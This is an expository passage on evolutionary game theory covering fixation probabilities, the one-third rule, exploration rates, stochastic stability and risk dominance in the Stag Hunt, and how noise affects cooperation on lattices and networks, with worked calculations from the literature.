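Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, give a benchmark for the case where payoffs don't matter. If one of 20 players starts with a different strategy, all 20 end up with the same one after 142 revisions on average, or about seven per player. Usually that player's original strategy has disappeared. It takes over in one case in 20, after 760 revisions on average.

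A payoff advantage doesn't always make a successful takeover faster. If a strategy always earns more than its rival but its lead shrinks as it spreads, raising β slightly from zero slows the takeover. The advantage speeds it up only when β is larger.

### Weak selection and the one-third rule

Many analytical results concern weak selection, in which payoffs make only a small correction to chance. The fixation probability is then approximately linear in β, and for the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is about 0.05 − 9.975β. At β = 0.001, this formula gives 0.040, close to the exact 0.041. At β = 0.01, it gives −0.05, which is impossible for a probability. So selection isn't weak at β = 0.01, even though each comparison is close to a coin toss. Weak selection requires the product of β, the payoff gap and the population size to be small, and here that product is 4.2.

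The best-known result for weak selection is the one-third rule, which gives the condition for a single player's new strategy to be more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone, that is, for φ(1) to exceed 1/N. We can derive it from step 3 above. When β is small, the product γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k) is about 1 minus β times the sum of the payoff differences π_C − π_D for one to k cooperators. Summing these products over k from 1 to N − 1 counts the difference at one cooperator N − 1 times, the difference at two cooperators N − 2 times, and so on, so states with few cooperators receive more weight.

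In a large population, these weights fall linearly from their highest value, when cooperators are very rare, to zero, when everyone cooperates. Weighted this way, the average share of cooperators is one third. The payoff difference is also linear in the share of cooperators, so its weighted average equals its value at one third. A new strategy therefore has a better than neutral chance of taking over if it would earn more than the old one in a population where a third of the players used it. In a Stag Hunt, this means the dividing line must be below one third.

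In Traulsen and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the dividing line is near one half, so neither strategy passes the test when rare. At β = 0.01, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 0.022 and a lone hare hunter with probability 0.033, both below 0.05. If the payoff from catching a stag together were 6 instead of 4, the line would be at a quarter in a large population, or at six stag hunters among 20. A lone stag hunter's chance of taking over would then be 0.054 at β = 0.005, 0.049 at β = 0.01 and 0.0006 at β = 0.1.

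In this example, noise weakens selection but can also help stag hunting spread. With little noise, the stag hunter is almost certain to give up before enough others join her. With more noise, mistakes sometimes carry the population past six stag hunters, and selection then favours them. The gain over 0.05 is small, but no level of noise can produce one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

When selection is weak, such results depend little on the exact shape of the Fermi curve. Wu and colleagues expanded the fixation probability in powers of β for a general imitation function g, which gives the probability of copying for each payoff difference. All functions with g(0) > 0 and a positive slope at zero agree up to the term in β², once we rescale β by 2g′(0)/g(0). The one-third rule therefore holds for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a straight-line rule with the same slope as the Fermi curve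 changes a lone cooperator's fixation probability by only about 1 per cent at β = 0.01, but makes it nearly nine times smaller at β = 0.05.

Players who are reluctant to switch behave as if selection were stronger, because the payoff difference has more influence on the few switches they make. For example, adding 2 to the exponent in the Fermi formula makes a player copy less often but raises the rescaling factor from 1 to 1.76.

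Moran processes agree with one another and with imitation only up to the term in β, although the version with exponential fitness also agrees up to β². Wu and colleagues also construct an exception to the one-third rule, in which the probability of copying depends on the cube of the payoff difference. Small differences then have almost no effect, the terms in β and β² vanish, and the one-third rule generally fails. The theory does not cover imitate-if-better, because its copying probability jumps where the payoff difference is zero and it has no weak-selection limit.

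The rule also requires β to be small compared with 1/N. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* notes that how selection strength and population size approach their limits can create or remove surprising effects of finite size. For a fixed β, a large enough population behaves as the replicator equation predicts, and a rare strategy that starts at a disadvantage has almost no chance of taking over.

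### What exploration adds

Exploration removes the absorbing states, so the natural measure of cooperation becomes its long-run average. The easiest case to calculate is extremely rare exploration, shown in the last column of the first table. The modeller works out the fixation probability for every pair of strategies and treats the population as jumping from one uniform state to another. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) still uses this method with the Fermi rule. But people in experiments explore far more often than the method assumes, and more frequent exploration can completely change the result.

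With only two strategies, exploration can't change which one is more common. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show for a wide class of processes that cooperators are in the majority on average if

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2),

whatever the exploration rate or the intensity of selection. In the 20-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the left side is 74 and the right side is 116, so defectors always lead. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) describes this independence from the exploration rate as a peculiarity of the two-strategy case.

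A third strategy can reverse the outcome. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009), Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues simulated 100 players who met in random groups of five. Each could put 1 into a pot, which was tripled and shared equally. Players followed imitate-if-better, except that with probability μ they picked a strategy at random. When they could only contribute or defect, defectors were the majority at every μ. The researchers then added punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.3 to take 1 from each defector in their group.

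When exploration is rare, defectors still win. A population of punishers has nobody to punish, so ordinary cooperators earn the same as punishers and can replace them by chance. Once they have, a single defector can take over. When exploration is frequent, ordinary cooperators become the most common type.

A player who contributes 1 gets back 3/5, a net loss of 0.4. A defector avoids this loss but loses 1 for every punisher among the other four players. So defectors earn less than cooperators once punishers make up more than a tenth of the population. Exploration alone keeps the average share of each strategy at μ/3 or more, which is above a tenth when μ is above 0.3. Cooperators also earn more than punishers, because they don't give up any of their payoff to punish defectors.

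At μ = 0.5, the population equation for this rule settles at about 58 per cent cooperators, 24 per cent punishers and 18 per cent defectors. Random choice alone would make 67 per cent of the population contributors, because two of the three strategies contribute. Selection, acting in a population where punishers never disappear, raises this to about 82 per cent.

Letting players stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1 changes the result when exploration is rare but hardly affects it when exploration is frequent. Players who stay out can replace defectors, and contributors can then replace the players who stay out. When exploration is rare, a population of 100 consists entirely of punishers 94 per cent of the time, because ordinary cooperators need about 100 attempts on average to replace punishers by chance.

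Even without punishment, exploration can also increase cooperation if players meet repeatedly. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) studies repeated donation games in which a player's strategy consists of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the partner has cooperated and one for cooperating after the partner has defected. Players used the Fermi rule with β = 10. When exploration was rare, they cooperated little unless the benefit b was more than twice the cost c. With 100 players and an exploration rate between 0.01 and 0.03, cooperation was common even when b was only slightly larger than c.

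They explain this with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. In a population without defectors, always cooperating earns as much as generous tit-for-tat and can spread by chance, after which defectors take over. Moderate exploration keeps a few defectors in the population, so generous tit-for-tat has a constant advantage over always cooperating. It also keeps introducing generous players into populations of defectors, and these players do well once there are enough of them.

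With b = 1 and c = 0.7, this small model produces about 90 per cent cooperation when the exploration rate is between roughly 0.025 and 0.06. Below 0.004, almost everyone defects almost all the time. The peak disappears if the only strategies are always defect and generous tit-for-tat, because it depends on exploration preventing the slow drift towards always cooperating.

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) also finds the most cooperation at intermediate exploration rates. Cooperation falls to about 50 per cent when exploration is too rare or too frequent. In *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019), by contrast, exploration mostly reduces cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, especially when many players are imitators. In *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates*,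 where players respond to reputations, the effect depends on the social norm that determines which actions earn a good reputation.

These models also tend to assume that an exploring player is equally likely to try any strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with plausible alternatives in which some strategies are harder to reach than others. Cooperation fell in both a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game with punishment. So to predict the effect of exploration, we need to know which strategies people try as well as how often they explore.

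### Cycles that chance keeps going

The swings between cooperation and defection that Bladon and colleagues found in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be fairly regular. In their ten-round game, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, and tit-for-tat players lose 0.8 for the effort of remembering the last move. Tit-for-tat spreads among defectors once about a tenth of the population uses it. Players who always cooperate then do slightly better because they avoid this loss, and their success allows defectors to return.

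Under the standard replicator equation with mutation, the mixture of all three strategies becomes stable when the rate of random switching from each strategy to each of the others exceeds about 0.0016. Above about 0.005, a state of nearly all defectors is no longer stable, so the population spirals in to the mixture, the only state where it can settle.

A finite population never quite settles, because random switches keep pushing it away from the mixture. It circles back each time, and some of the pushes reinforce the circling, much as small pushes keep a swing going. In a Moran process with 12,000 players and a switching rate of 0.01, a full cycle takes about 125 units of time, where each player comes up for replacement once per unit on average. The cycles are faster under the Fermi rule. They also tend to be larger at the same exploration rate, because the mixture is closer to becoming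 unstable.

The swings shrink as the population grows, but with 10,000 players they can still be about as large as a strategy's average share. Bladon and colleagues point out that someone who watched for much less than a full cycle could see cooperation remain the most common strategy throughout.

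## Which equilibrium does a noisy population favour in the long run?

Under deterministic dynamics, the hunters in the Stag Hunt example (R = 5, S = 0, T = 3, P = 4) all end up permanently hunting stag if more than two thirds of them do so at the start, and permanently hunting hare if fewer do.

If players occasionally make mistakes, neither state is permanent. Every so often, enough mistakes happen close together to carry the population across the two-thirds line, and it settles in the other state. These moves can be far more likely in one direction than the other, so the population may spend almost all of its time in one state. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not fall to zero as the error rate does.

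Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this idea in 1990, and two articles in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* developed it. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob found that continual mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that can survive in the long run. Young reached a similar conclusion in *The Evolution of Conventions*, where players respond to a random sample of others' past actions.

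### Counting errors

Szabó and Fáth illustrate the method with this Stag Hunt. Everyone plays everyone else, and players revise one at a time. A revising player chooses the best response with probability 1 − ε and the other strategy with probability ε.

Suppose there are 12 players. Hare is a player's best response if seven or fewer of the other 11 hunt stag, and stag is if eight or more do. (Szabó and Fáth's text swaps these best responses, but their calculation uses the right ones.) If everyone hunts hare, eight players have to switch by mistake before stag becomes the best response for the rest. If everyone hunts stag, four mistakes are enough to make hare the best response. The mistakes have to come close together, because players who revise in between tend to correct them. The chance of leaving all-Hare is therefore roughly proportional to ε⁸, and the chance of leaving all-Stag to ε⁴.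 In a population of N, leaving all-Hare takes about 2N/3 mistakes, and leaving all-Stag takes about N/3.

We can also calculate exactly how the population divides its time. Let P(n) be the long-run share of time with n stag hunters. Since n changes by only one at a time, the population must move from n to n + 1 as often as it moves back. When n is 7 or less, the upward move is an error and the downward move is not, so

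P(n) × (12 − n)/12 × ε = P(n + 1) × (n + 1)/12 × (1 − ε).

When n is 8 or more, ε and 1 − ε change places. Multiplying the 12 ratios P(n + 1)/P(n) together cancels the factors 12 − n and n + 1, which leaves

P(12)/P(0) = [ε/(1 − ε)]⁸ × [(1 − ε)/ε]⁴ = [ε/(1 − ε)]⁴.

All-Hare is therefore 6,561 times as common as all-Stag when ε = 0.1, and about 96 million times as common when ε = 0.01. It is the only stochastically stable state, even though everyone would earn more if all hunted stag.

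### Risk dominance

What matters in this calculation is the position of the dividing line. If it is above one half, more errors are needed to leave all-Hare than to leave all-Stag. In terms of payoffs, this means

P − S > R − T.

The left side is what a player loses by being the only one to hunt stag, 4 − 0 = 4. The right side is what a player loses by being the only one to hunt hare, 5 − 3 = 2. Moving S and T to the other sides gives P + T > R + S, so hare also has the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses either strategy with equal probability. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this criterion as a way for rational players to choose between equilibria, and called a strategy that meets it risk-dominant. The same criterion emerges from the evolutionary models, although their players don't reason about risk.

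The gain from cooperation can be large without changing the result. With the other payoffs fixed, all-Stag would become stochastically stable only if the reward for catching a stag together exceeded 7. At a reward of 6.9, a population would still spend nearly all of its time hunting hare for a payoff of 4.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen derived a condition for which of two strategies is more common under imitation with exploration. In a large population, it reduces to the same comparison of R + S with T + P, so risk dominance isn't specific to best response. But risk dominance is a criterion for games with two strategies, and *The Evolution of Conventions* finds that it and stochastic stability can select different equilibria in games with more strategies.

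### Games with a potential

Counting errors works well when every error is equally likely. Under the logit rule, errors that lose more payoff are rarer, so we need to add up the payoff losses, which is easy in potential games.

A potential game has a single function V of all players' strategies that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. For two hunters, we can set V = 4 if both hunt hare, 2 if both hunt stag, and 0 if they choose differently. If one hunter switches from hare to stag while the other hunts hare, her payoff falls from 4 to 0, and V also falls by 4. If the other hunts stag, the same switch raises her payoff from 3 to 5, and V rises by 2.

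Not every game has such a function. Szabó and Borsos describe a test that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved. One player switches strategy, then the other, then each switches back in the same order, and the test adds up the switching player's payoff change at each step. A potential exists only if the total is zero for every such loop. For the hunters, starting from hare–hare, the changes are −4, +2, −2 and +4, which total zero. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The loser can always gain 2 by turning her coin over, so the changes around the loop can add up to 8, and the game has no potential.

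Every symmetric game with two players and two strategies, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, has a potential V. For the burglars, V is 1 if both confess, −1 if both stay silent and 0 otherwise. V measures what players gain or lose by changing their own strategy but leaves out the effect on the other player, so it doesn't measure welfare.

When players in a potential game revise one at a time and follow the logit rule, the long-run probability of any combination of strategies s is proportional to exp[V(s)/K], where V is the game's potential function and K is the noise level.

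1. Let s and s′ be two combinations that differ only in one player's strategy. Under the logit rule, the probability of moving from s to s′ divided by the probability of moving back is exp([u(s′) − u(s)]/K), where u is that player's payoff. The denominators of the logit formula cancel because the other players' strategies are the same in both.
2. In a potential game, u(s′) − u(s) = V(s′) − V(s). So if each combination's probability is proportional to exp(V/K), the population moves from s to s′ exactly as often as it moves back.
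3. This holds for every pair of combinations that a single revision connects, so the probabilities do not change over time. Every combination can be reached from every other, so no other long-run distribution is possible.

For two hunters at K = 1, the weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for both hunting hare, e² ≈ 7.4 for both hunting stag, and 1 for each of the two mismatches. Dividing each by their sum, 64.0, gives the middle row of the table.

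| K | Both hunt hare | Both hunt stag | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

As the noise K falls, the probability concentrates on the combination of strategies with the highest potential V. The potential at hare–hare minus the potential at stag–stag is 4 − 2, which equals (P − S) − (R − T). So for two hunters, the potential is higher at hare–hare exactly when hare is risk-dominant.

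Hare's advantage grows with the population. If N players all play one another and average their payoffs, V is lower by N in all-Stag than in all-Hare, so all-Hare is exp(N/K) times as likely, or about 163,000 times for 12 players at K = 1. Szabó and Fáth warn that, in some games, increasing the population at a fixed low noise level can favour a different state from reducing the noise to zero in a fixed population. Both favour hare in this game.

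None of this applies directly to the Fermi rule, because the payoff difference an imitator responds to need not equal the change in V.

### The link to magnets

The distribution exp(V/K) is the Boltzmann distribution with −V as the energy. Physicists can therefore reuse results about the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down, neighbouring atoms tend to line up, and an external field may favour one direction.

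Roy Glauber added a rule for change over time in 1963. A randomly chosen atom flips with probability

1/(1 + exp[ΔE/K]),

where ΔE is the resulting change in energy. Equation 83 of *Evolutionary games on graphs* has a minus sign in front of ΔE, which would make flips that raise the energy the more likely ones. This must be a slip, since the equations that follow it, and the remark that the dynamics favours lower energy, are correct only with the plus sign. With ΔE = −ΔV, Glauber's rule is the logit rule for two strategies.

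The Stag Hunt translates directly. Write σ = 1 for a hare hunter and σ = −1 for a stag hunter. The potential for two neighbours is then

1.5 + 1.5σσ′ + 0.5(σ + σ′).

The term in σσ′ raises payoffs when players match, like the attraction between neighbouring atoms. The last term acts as a field that favours hare, and it is zero if neither strategy is risk-dominant.

Without a field, the Ising model on a square lattice has a sharp transition. If players get 1 from each neighbour who makes the same choice and nothing from the others, as they might when choosing between Linux and Windows, the transition is at K ≈ 1.13. Below that value, one strategy comes to prevail, and it could be either. Above it, neither does, although neighbours still match more often than they would by chance.

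### Errors that depend on the situation

The error-counting argument assumes that players are as likely to make mistakes when everyone plays Stag as when everyone plays Hare. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows how much the long-run prediction depends on this assumption. In its example, two players each earn 8 if both choose strategy 1 and 6 if both choose strategy 2. If they choose differently, the one with strategy 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Strategy 1 is the best response only when more than three fifths of the others use it, so strategy 2 is risk-dominant, and the population favours it in the long run if errors are equally frequent in both states.

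But if the errors are experiments, players who earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to make them. Players who earn 6 might try strategy 1 in the hope that others will follow. Suppose the error rate is ε near the equilibrium with payoff 6 and εᵃ near the one with payoff 8. In a large population, the prediction reverses when a is greater than 3/2, because the smaller number of errors needed to leave the better equilibrium is then less likely than the larger number needed to reach it.

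Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, works out a case with the same dividing line and 101 players. Leaving the better equilibrium takes 40 errors and reaching it takes 60. If a = 2, the 40 errors are as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, so the better equilibrium becomes stochastically stable. Weidenholzer says players in the worse equilibrium make mistakes "twice as often", but a constant factor of two would not be enough. The error rate in the better equilibrium has to fall to zero faster than in the worse one.

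In the Stag Hunt with 12 players, a must be greater than 2. With a = 3 and ε = 0.01, leaving all-Hare takes eight errors, which have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, while leaving all-Stag takes four, which have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁸.

Bergin and Lipman also prove a more general result: by choosing suitable error rates for each state, a modeller can come as close as they like to any long-run outcome that is possible without errors, however small the rates are. These outcomes include any division of time between all-Hare and all-Stag. Adding errors to a model therefore narrows down the outcome only if the modeller also restricts how the error rates vary.

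They argue that a modeller needs to say what the errors are and why they happen, not that all patterns of errors are equally plausible. For example, players might experiment less as they earn more or gain experience, and they might miscalculate more often in complicated situations. The objection applies to any model that adds noise to represent bounded rationality without specifying where the noise comes from.

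### Which kinds of noise preserve the result?

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, responded to an earlier version of the objection. Let Δ be the payoff advantage of stag for a revising player. Blume assumes that

ln(probability of stag/probability of hare) = g(Δ)/K,

where g never falls as Δ rises. The logit rule is the case g(Δ) = Δ. When every error is equally likely, g depends only on the sign of Δ.

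The result holds if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), meaning that an error that loses a given amount of payoff is equally likely whichever strategy is the wrong one. In a large population, the long-run odds of all-Stag against all-Hare depend on the average of g(Δ) as the share of stag hunters goes from 0 to 1. In the example, Δ rises linearly from −4 to 2. The contributions from −2 to 0 cancel those from 0 to 2, leaving only those from −4 to −2, where hare is better. The average is therefore negative for any such g, so all-Hare is favoured in the long run.

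Blume also proves the converse, that if g lacks this symmetry, then in some two-strategy coordination game the noise selects the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. The symmetry doesn't require players to be alike. The noise still selects the risk-dominant strategy when some players make errors at a constant rate and others follow the logit rule.

Blume agrees with Bergin and Lipman that multiplying one state's error rate by a constant doesn't change which state is stochastically stable. But this result is a reliable guide to long-run behaviour only when errors are extremely rare. Suppose errors among the 12 players are a thousand times less common near all-Stag than near all-Hare. The chance of leaving all-Stag is then roughly (0.001ε)⁴, compared with ε⁸ for all-Hare, so all-Hare is favoured only if ε is below about 0.001. At ε = 0.01, an ordinary error rate, the population would spend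 most of its time hunting stag.

The disagreement is about what makes people err, which only data on their errors can settle. If errors depend on what a player stands to lose, the selection of hare is robust. A player loses 4 by making a mistake in all-Hare and only 2 in all-Stag, so players who take more care when more is at stake make fewer errors in all-Hare, which makes that state even harder to leave. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) describes a model of this kind by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull, in which players can control their errors at a cost. It argues that the result comes from players' attention to payoff losses and does not depend on the cost of control. If errors instead depend on how satisfied players are, stag hunters may experiment less because they earn more, and the result can reverse.

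Different kinds of symmetric noise can favour different equilibria when payoffs are nonlinear. Blume considers a group whose value to each member rises with the square of its membership. Suppose joining gives a loss of 1 if nobody else has joined and a gain of 2.5 if everyone else has. Joining is then the better choice only if more than 53 per cent of the others have joined, so equally likely errors favour staying out. But the average advantage of joining, taken over all possible shares of joiners, is −1 + 3.5/3, which is positive, so logit errors favour joining.

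Another weakness of the error-counting method is that a strategy nobody should use can change the result. Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong raised this objection, and Weidenholzer illustrates it with a game in which A is the risk-dominant strategy and B the more productive one. A third strategy, C, does worse than both against every opponent and also harms the opponent. An A-player who meets C loses 2W, while a B-player loses W. If W is large enough, a single player who chooses C by mistake makes B the best response for everyone else. With 101 players, however, W must exceed 297, while the other payoffs run from 0 to 4. The example seems contrived, but it shows that a rare mistake with a huge effect can matter more than many ordinary ones.

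### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time in the long run, which may come too late to matter. If 12 players all hunt stag and ε = 0.01, it takes about a million revisions on average until they all hunt hare, or 85,000 per player. At one revision per player per day, that is more than 230 years. With 24 players, it takes about 74 billion revisions, because eight errors have to occur close together instead of four. The reverse move, from all-Hare to all-Stag, takes about 10¹⁴ revisions even with 12 players.

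For a large, well-mixed population with rare errors, the starting point therefore predicts which equilibrium is played better than stochastic stability does. More noise shortens the wait for a switch between equilibria. Once the noise level K is high enough to remove the stag equilibrium under the logit rule, a large population moves to hare without needing an unlikely run of errors.

A noisy population can also reach its favoured equilibrium quickly when players interact only with a few neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching, but that evolutionary forces may well determine it when players have small sets of neighbours.

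Suppose the hunters stand in a circle and each plays only her two neighbours. Everyone hunts stag until one player switches to hare by mistake. Each of her neighbours now faces one hare hunter and one stag hunter, so the best response is hare, the risk-dominant strategy. Two times out of three, one of these neighbours revises before the first player corrects her mistake, and there are then two hare hunters side by side. Each has a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither wants to switch back, and the players on either side of the pair want to join them. Hare hunting spreads around the whole circle without further errors. With 24 players and ε = 0.01, this takes a few hundred revisions instead of 74 billion.

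The reverse move, from hare to stag, is much harder. A player on this circle hunts stag only if both of her neighbours do, so a small group of stag hunters shrinks from its edges. Weidenholzer shows that when each player has k neighbours on either side, k adjacent errors are enough to make the risk-dominant strategy spread, whatever the size of the population. Leaving the risk-dominant state in a population of N players takes at least N/(k + 1) errors, rounded down, which is 12 for the 24 hunters, where k = 1.

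This difference also protects the result from Bergin and Lipman's objection. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, prove that with local interaction, for any given pattern of state-dependent errors, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only one selected once the population is large enough. For example, if each error among the 24 stag hunters has probability ε³, one such error is still far more likely than 12 errors with probability ε each. Weidenholzer finds that with local interaction, the result also holds when a strategy like C is added.

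Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, find that convergence is fast on poorly connected, low-dimensional networks, such as a circle, and slow on well-connected ones, such as random networks. In the stag hunt, the strategy that spreads quickly around the circle is the less productive one. People behaved similarly in an experiment reported in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998). Fixed groups of three quickly coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoff, while players who interacted with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

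## Does noise help or harm cooperation on a network?

Under the Fermi rule, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma die out in any large, well-mixed population at any noise level. They can survive on a network because neighbouring cooperators raise one another's payoffs. They need some noise to survive on a square lattice, but on some networks with many triangles they withstand the most temptation to defect when there is no noise.

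### Lattices without noise

The model that drew attention to this subject had no noise. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid to play the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which R = 1, P = S = 0 and T is above 1. In *Necessity and Chance*, May describes a version in which each player plays her eight nearest neighbours and herself (which makes more sense if each square holds a group rather than a person). All players then simultaneously switch to the strategy of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, themselves included.

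The outcome depends on what happens where cooperators and defectors meet. On a straight border, a cooperator scores 6, because her neighbourhood contains six cooperators, including herself, and a defector scores 3T. Defectors on the border therefore switch to cooperation if T is below 2. At the corner of a block of defectors, a defector has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5T. The cooperators near that corner also have a cooperating neighbour who scores 9 because she has no defecting neighbours, so they switch to defection only if T is above 1.8.

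When T is between 1.8 and 2, blocks of defectors grow at their corners and shrink along their sides. The pattern keeps changing, but the share of cooperators hovers around 0.318 for almost any starting arrangement. If the population starts with a single defector in the middle, the pattern is symmetrical, and May compares it to a Persian carpet.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that most societies have no clock that makes everyone revise their strategies at once. They ran the same model on a 99 × 99 grid, starting with one defector in the middle, but let only one player revise at a time. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting.

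A small calculation with T = 1.9 and a straight border suggests why. If all the defectors on the border switch together, the new border is also straight and the cooperators keep advancing. If only one switches, the defectors on either side of her now have four cooperating neighbours instead of three, and score 7.6. The most successful cooperators she can see score 7, so she switches back at her next revision unless something else has changed by then. Defectors can advance at corners without moving together, because a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 5T = 9.5, more than the 9 a cooperator can score at most.

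May called Huberman and Glance's view "extreme" because many biological populations do have separate generations. He also reported that cooperators and defectors still coexist for a broad range of the temptation T when players revise at different times, sit at irregular positions or sometimes copy a neighbour who didn't score highest, and that only the "Persian carpet" patterns disappear. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Huberman and Glance reran a case with a high T. Szabó and Fáth compare simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating on a lattice with eight neighbours and a little noise. They find that cooperators survive under one-at-a-time updating, but only up to a lower T than under simultaneous updating. Huberman and Glance also found that players cooperated more when they responded to out-of-date scores, and that longer delays increased this effect.

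Some of the cooperation in deterministic models depends on geometry. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) notes that a solid rectangle of cooperators, at least three by three, can resist invasion at any T between 5/3 and 8/3 if players don't play themselves. A defector beside the rectangle earns 3T, while a cooperator in its interior earns 8, so the cooperators on the edge have no reason to switch. Such a rectangle survives only if it happens to be there at the start. To remove this effect, the study keeps the copying rule but moves the players to random regular graphs, where links are random but every player has the same number of neighbours.

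### Simulating the Fermi rule

With the Fermi rule, researchers can change the amount of error while keeping everything else the same. Szabó and colleagues did this in 2005 for the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on networks where everyone has four neighbours, including the square lattice.

1. Put a player on each site of the lattice and join opposite edges, so that nobody is at a border. Make each player a cooperator or a defector with equal probability.
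2. Pick a player at random, and then one of her four neighbours at random.
3. Work out what each of these two earns from her own four neighbours. A cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns T.
4. Let the first player copy the second with the probability given by the Fermi rule.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. One unit of time is as many repetitions as there are players.
6. Once the share of cooperators has stopped drifting, average it over a long period.
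7. Raise T a little and start again, until cooperators die out. The value of T at which this happens is the critical temptation for that level of noise.

The lattice has to be large, because in a small population one strategy soon takes over by chance. Szabó and colleagues used between 160,000 and 4 million players. Hauert and Szabó (2005) followed the same procedure in *Game theory and physics* and averaged over 10,000 to a million units of time.

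### The square lattice needs some noise

On the square lattice, the critical temptation is highest when K is about 0.32. At this level of noise, a player who earns 1 more than her neighbour copies that neighbour by mistake about once in 24 comparisons. The critical temptation falls to 1 both as K approaches 0 and as K grows without limit. According to Szabó and Fáth, when the temptation T is 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151. At that temptation, a population with K = 0.05 would lose all its cooperators, but would keep some if its players became careless enough to bring K into this range.

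These effects occur only in a very narrow range of temptation. The critical temptation is 1.0728 at K = 0.4, and *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* puts its maximum at 1.078. Even with the best level of noise, cooperators die out if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 8 per cent higher than the payoff for cooperating with one.

The condition is just as demanding in the donation game. Hauert and Szabó express the cost of cooperating as a fraction r of its net benefit, so r = c/(b − c). At K = 0.1, cooperators survive only if r is below 0.0211, so the benefit must be more than 48 times the cost. Biologists' rule for cooperation between relatives is much less strict, since the benefit to a full sibling only has to be more than twice the cost. Hauert and Szabó say a major reason for the difference is that their players are unrelated.

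A two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, with T = 1.05, illustrates why mistakes might help cooperators. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector beside the block earns 1.05. One of these defectors soon copies a cooperator. The defector that borders both this newcomer and a member of the block now earns 2.1, while that member still earns 2.

| Comparison at T = 1.05 | K = 0.02 | K = 0.4 | K = 10 |
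|---|---|---|---|
| Defector earning 1.05 copies cooperator earning 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Defector earning 2.1 copies cooperator earning 2 | 0.007 | 0.44 | 0.498 |

When a defector and a cooperator have the same number of cooperating neighbours, the defector earns slightly more. At very low noise, this slight lead decides almost every such comparison. At K = 0.4, it hardly matters, but the cooperators' larger leads still do. At K = 10, neither matters much. This can't be the whole explanation, because defectors have some large leads too, such as when a defector with three cooperating neighbours meets a cooperator with one. But it fits the results at low noise. The slight leads are proportional to T − 1, so when K is smaller, T must be closer to 1 before players start to overlook them.

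It also predicts that moderate noise should help defectors when T is just below 1, because cooperators then have the slight leads. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* finds this effect on the square lattice. With T below 1, the game becomes a kind of Stag Hunt, and cooperators take over completely at low and high noise, but at intermediate noise defectors can survive for T as low as 0.94.

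Sakamoto and Ueda (2024), in *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, map the share of cooperators at many noise levels in the game that Hauert and Szabó used. The boundaries of the region where both strategies survive bend back in the same way. (Sakamoto and Ueda average payoffs over the four neighbours, so we must multiply their noise levels by four to compare them with the ones above.) Within this region, neighbours are especially likely to use the same strategy. The share of cooperators also keeps fluctuating, with slow swings larger than fast ones. A simulation that is too short can therefore give a misleading average even after the population appears settled.

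### Linked triangles make noise unnecessary

The kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet at their corners. Each player belongs to two triangles and so has four neighbours, the same number as on the square lattice. But Szabó and colleagues found that the critical temptation on the kagome lattice is 3/2 when K is close to 0 and keeps falling as K rises.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain this by following a single triangle of cooperators surrounded by defectors at low noise.

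1. Each of the three cooperators earns 2. Each also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members are defectors earning T.
2. One of these two defectors copies the cooperator at the shared corner, since 2 is more than T. The newcomer has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. The player at the corner now has three and earns 3.
3. The remaining defector has two cooperating neighbours, the newcomer and the player at the corner, and earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, this is less than 3, so she copies the player at the corner when she looks at her.
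4. The second triangle now consists entirely of cooperators. The two newcomers earn 2 each, more than the defectors beyond them, and the process can start again from there.

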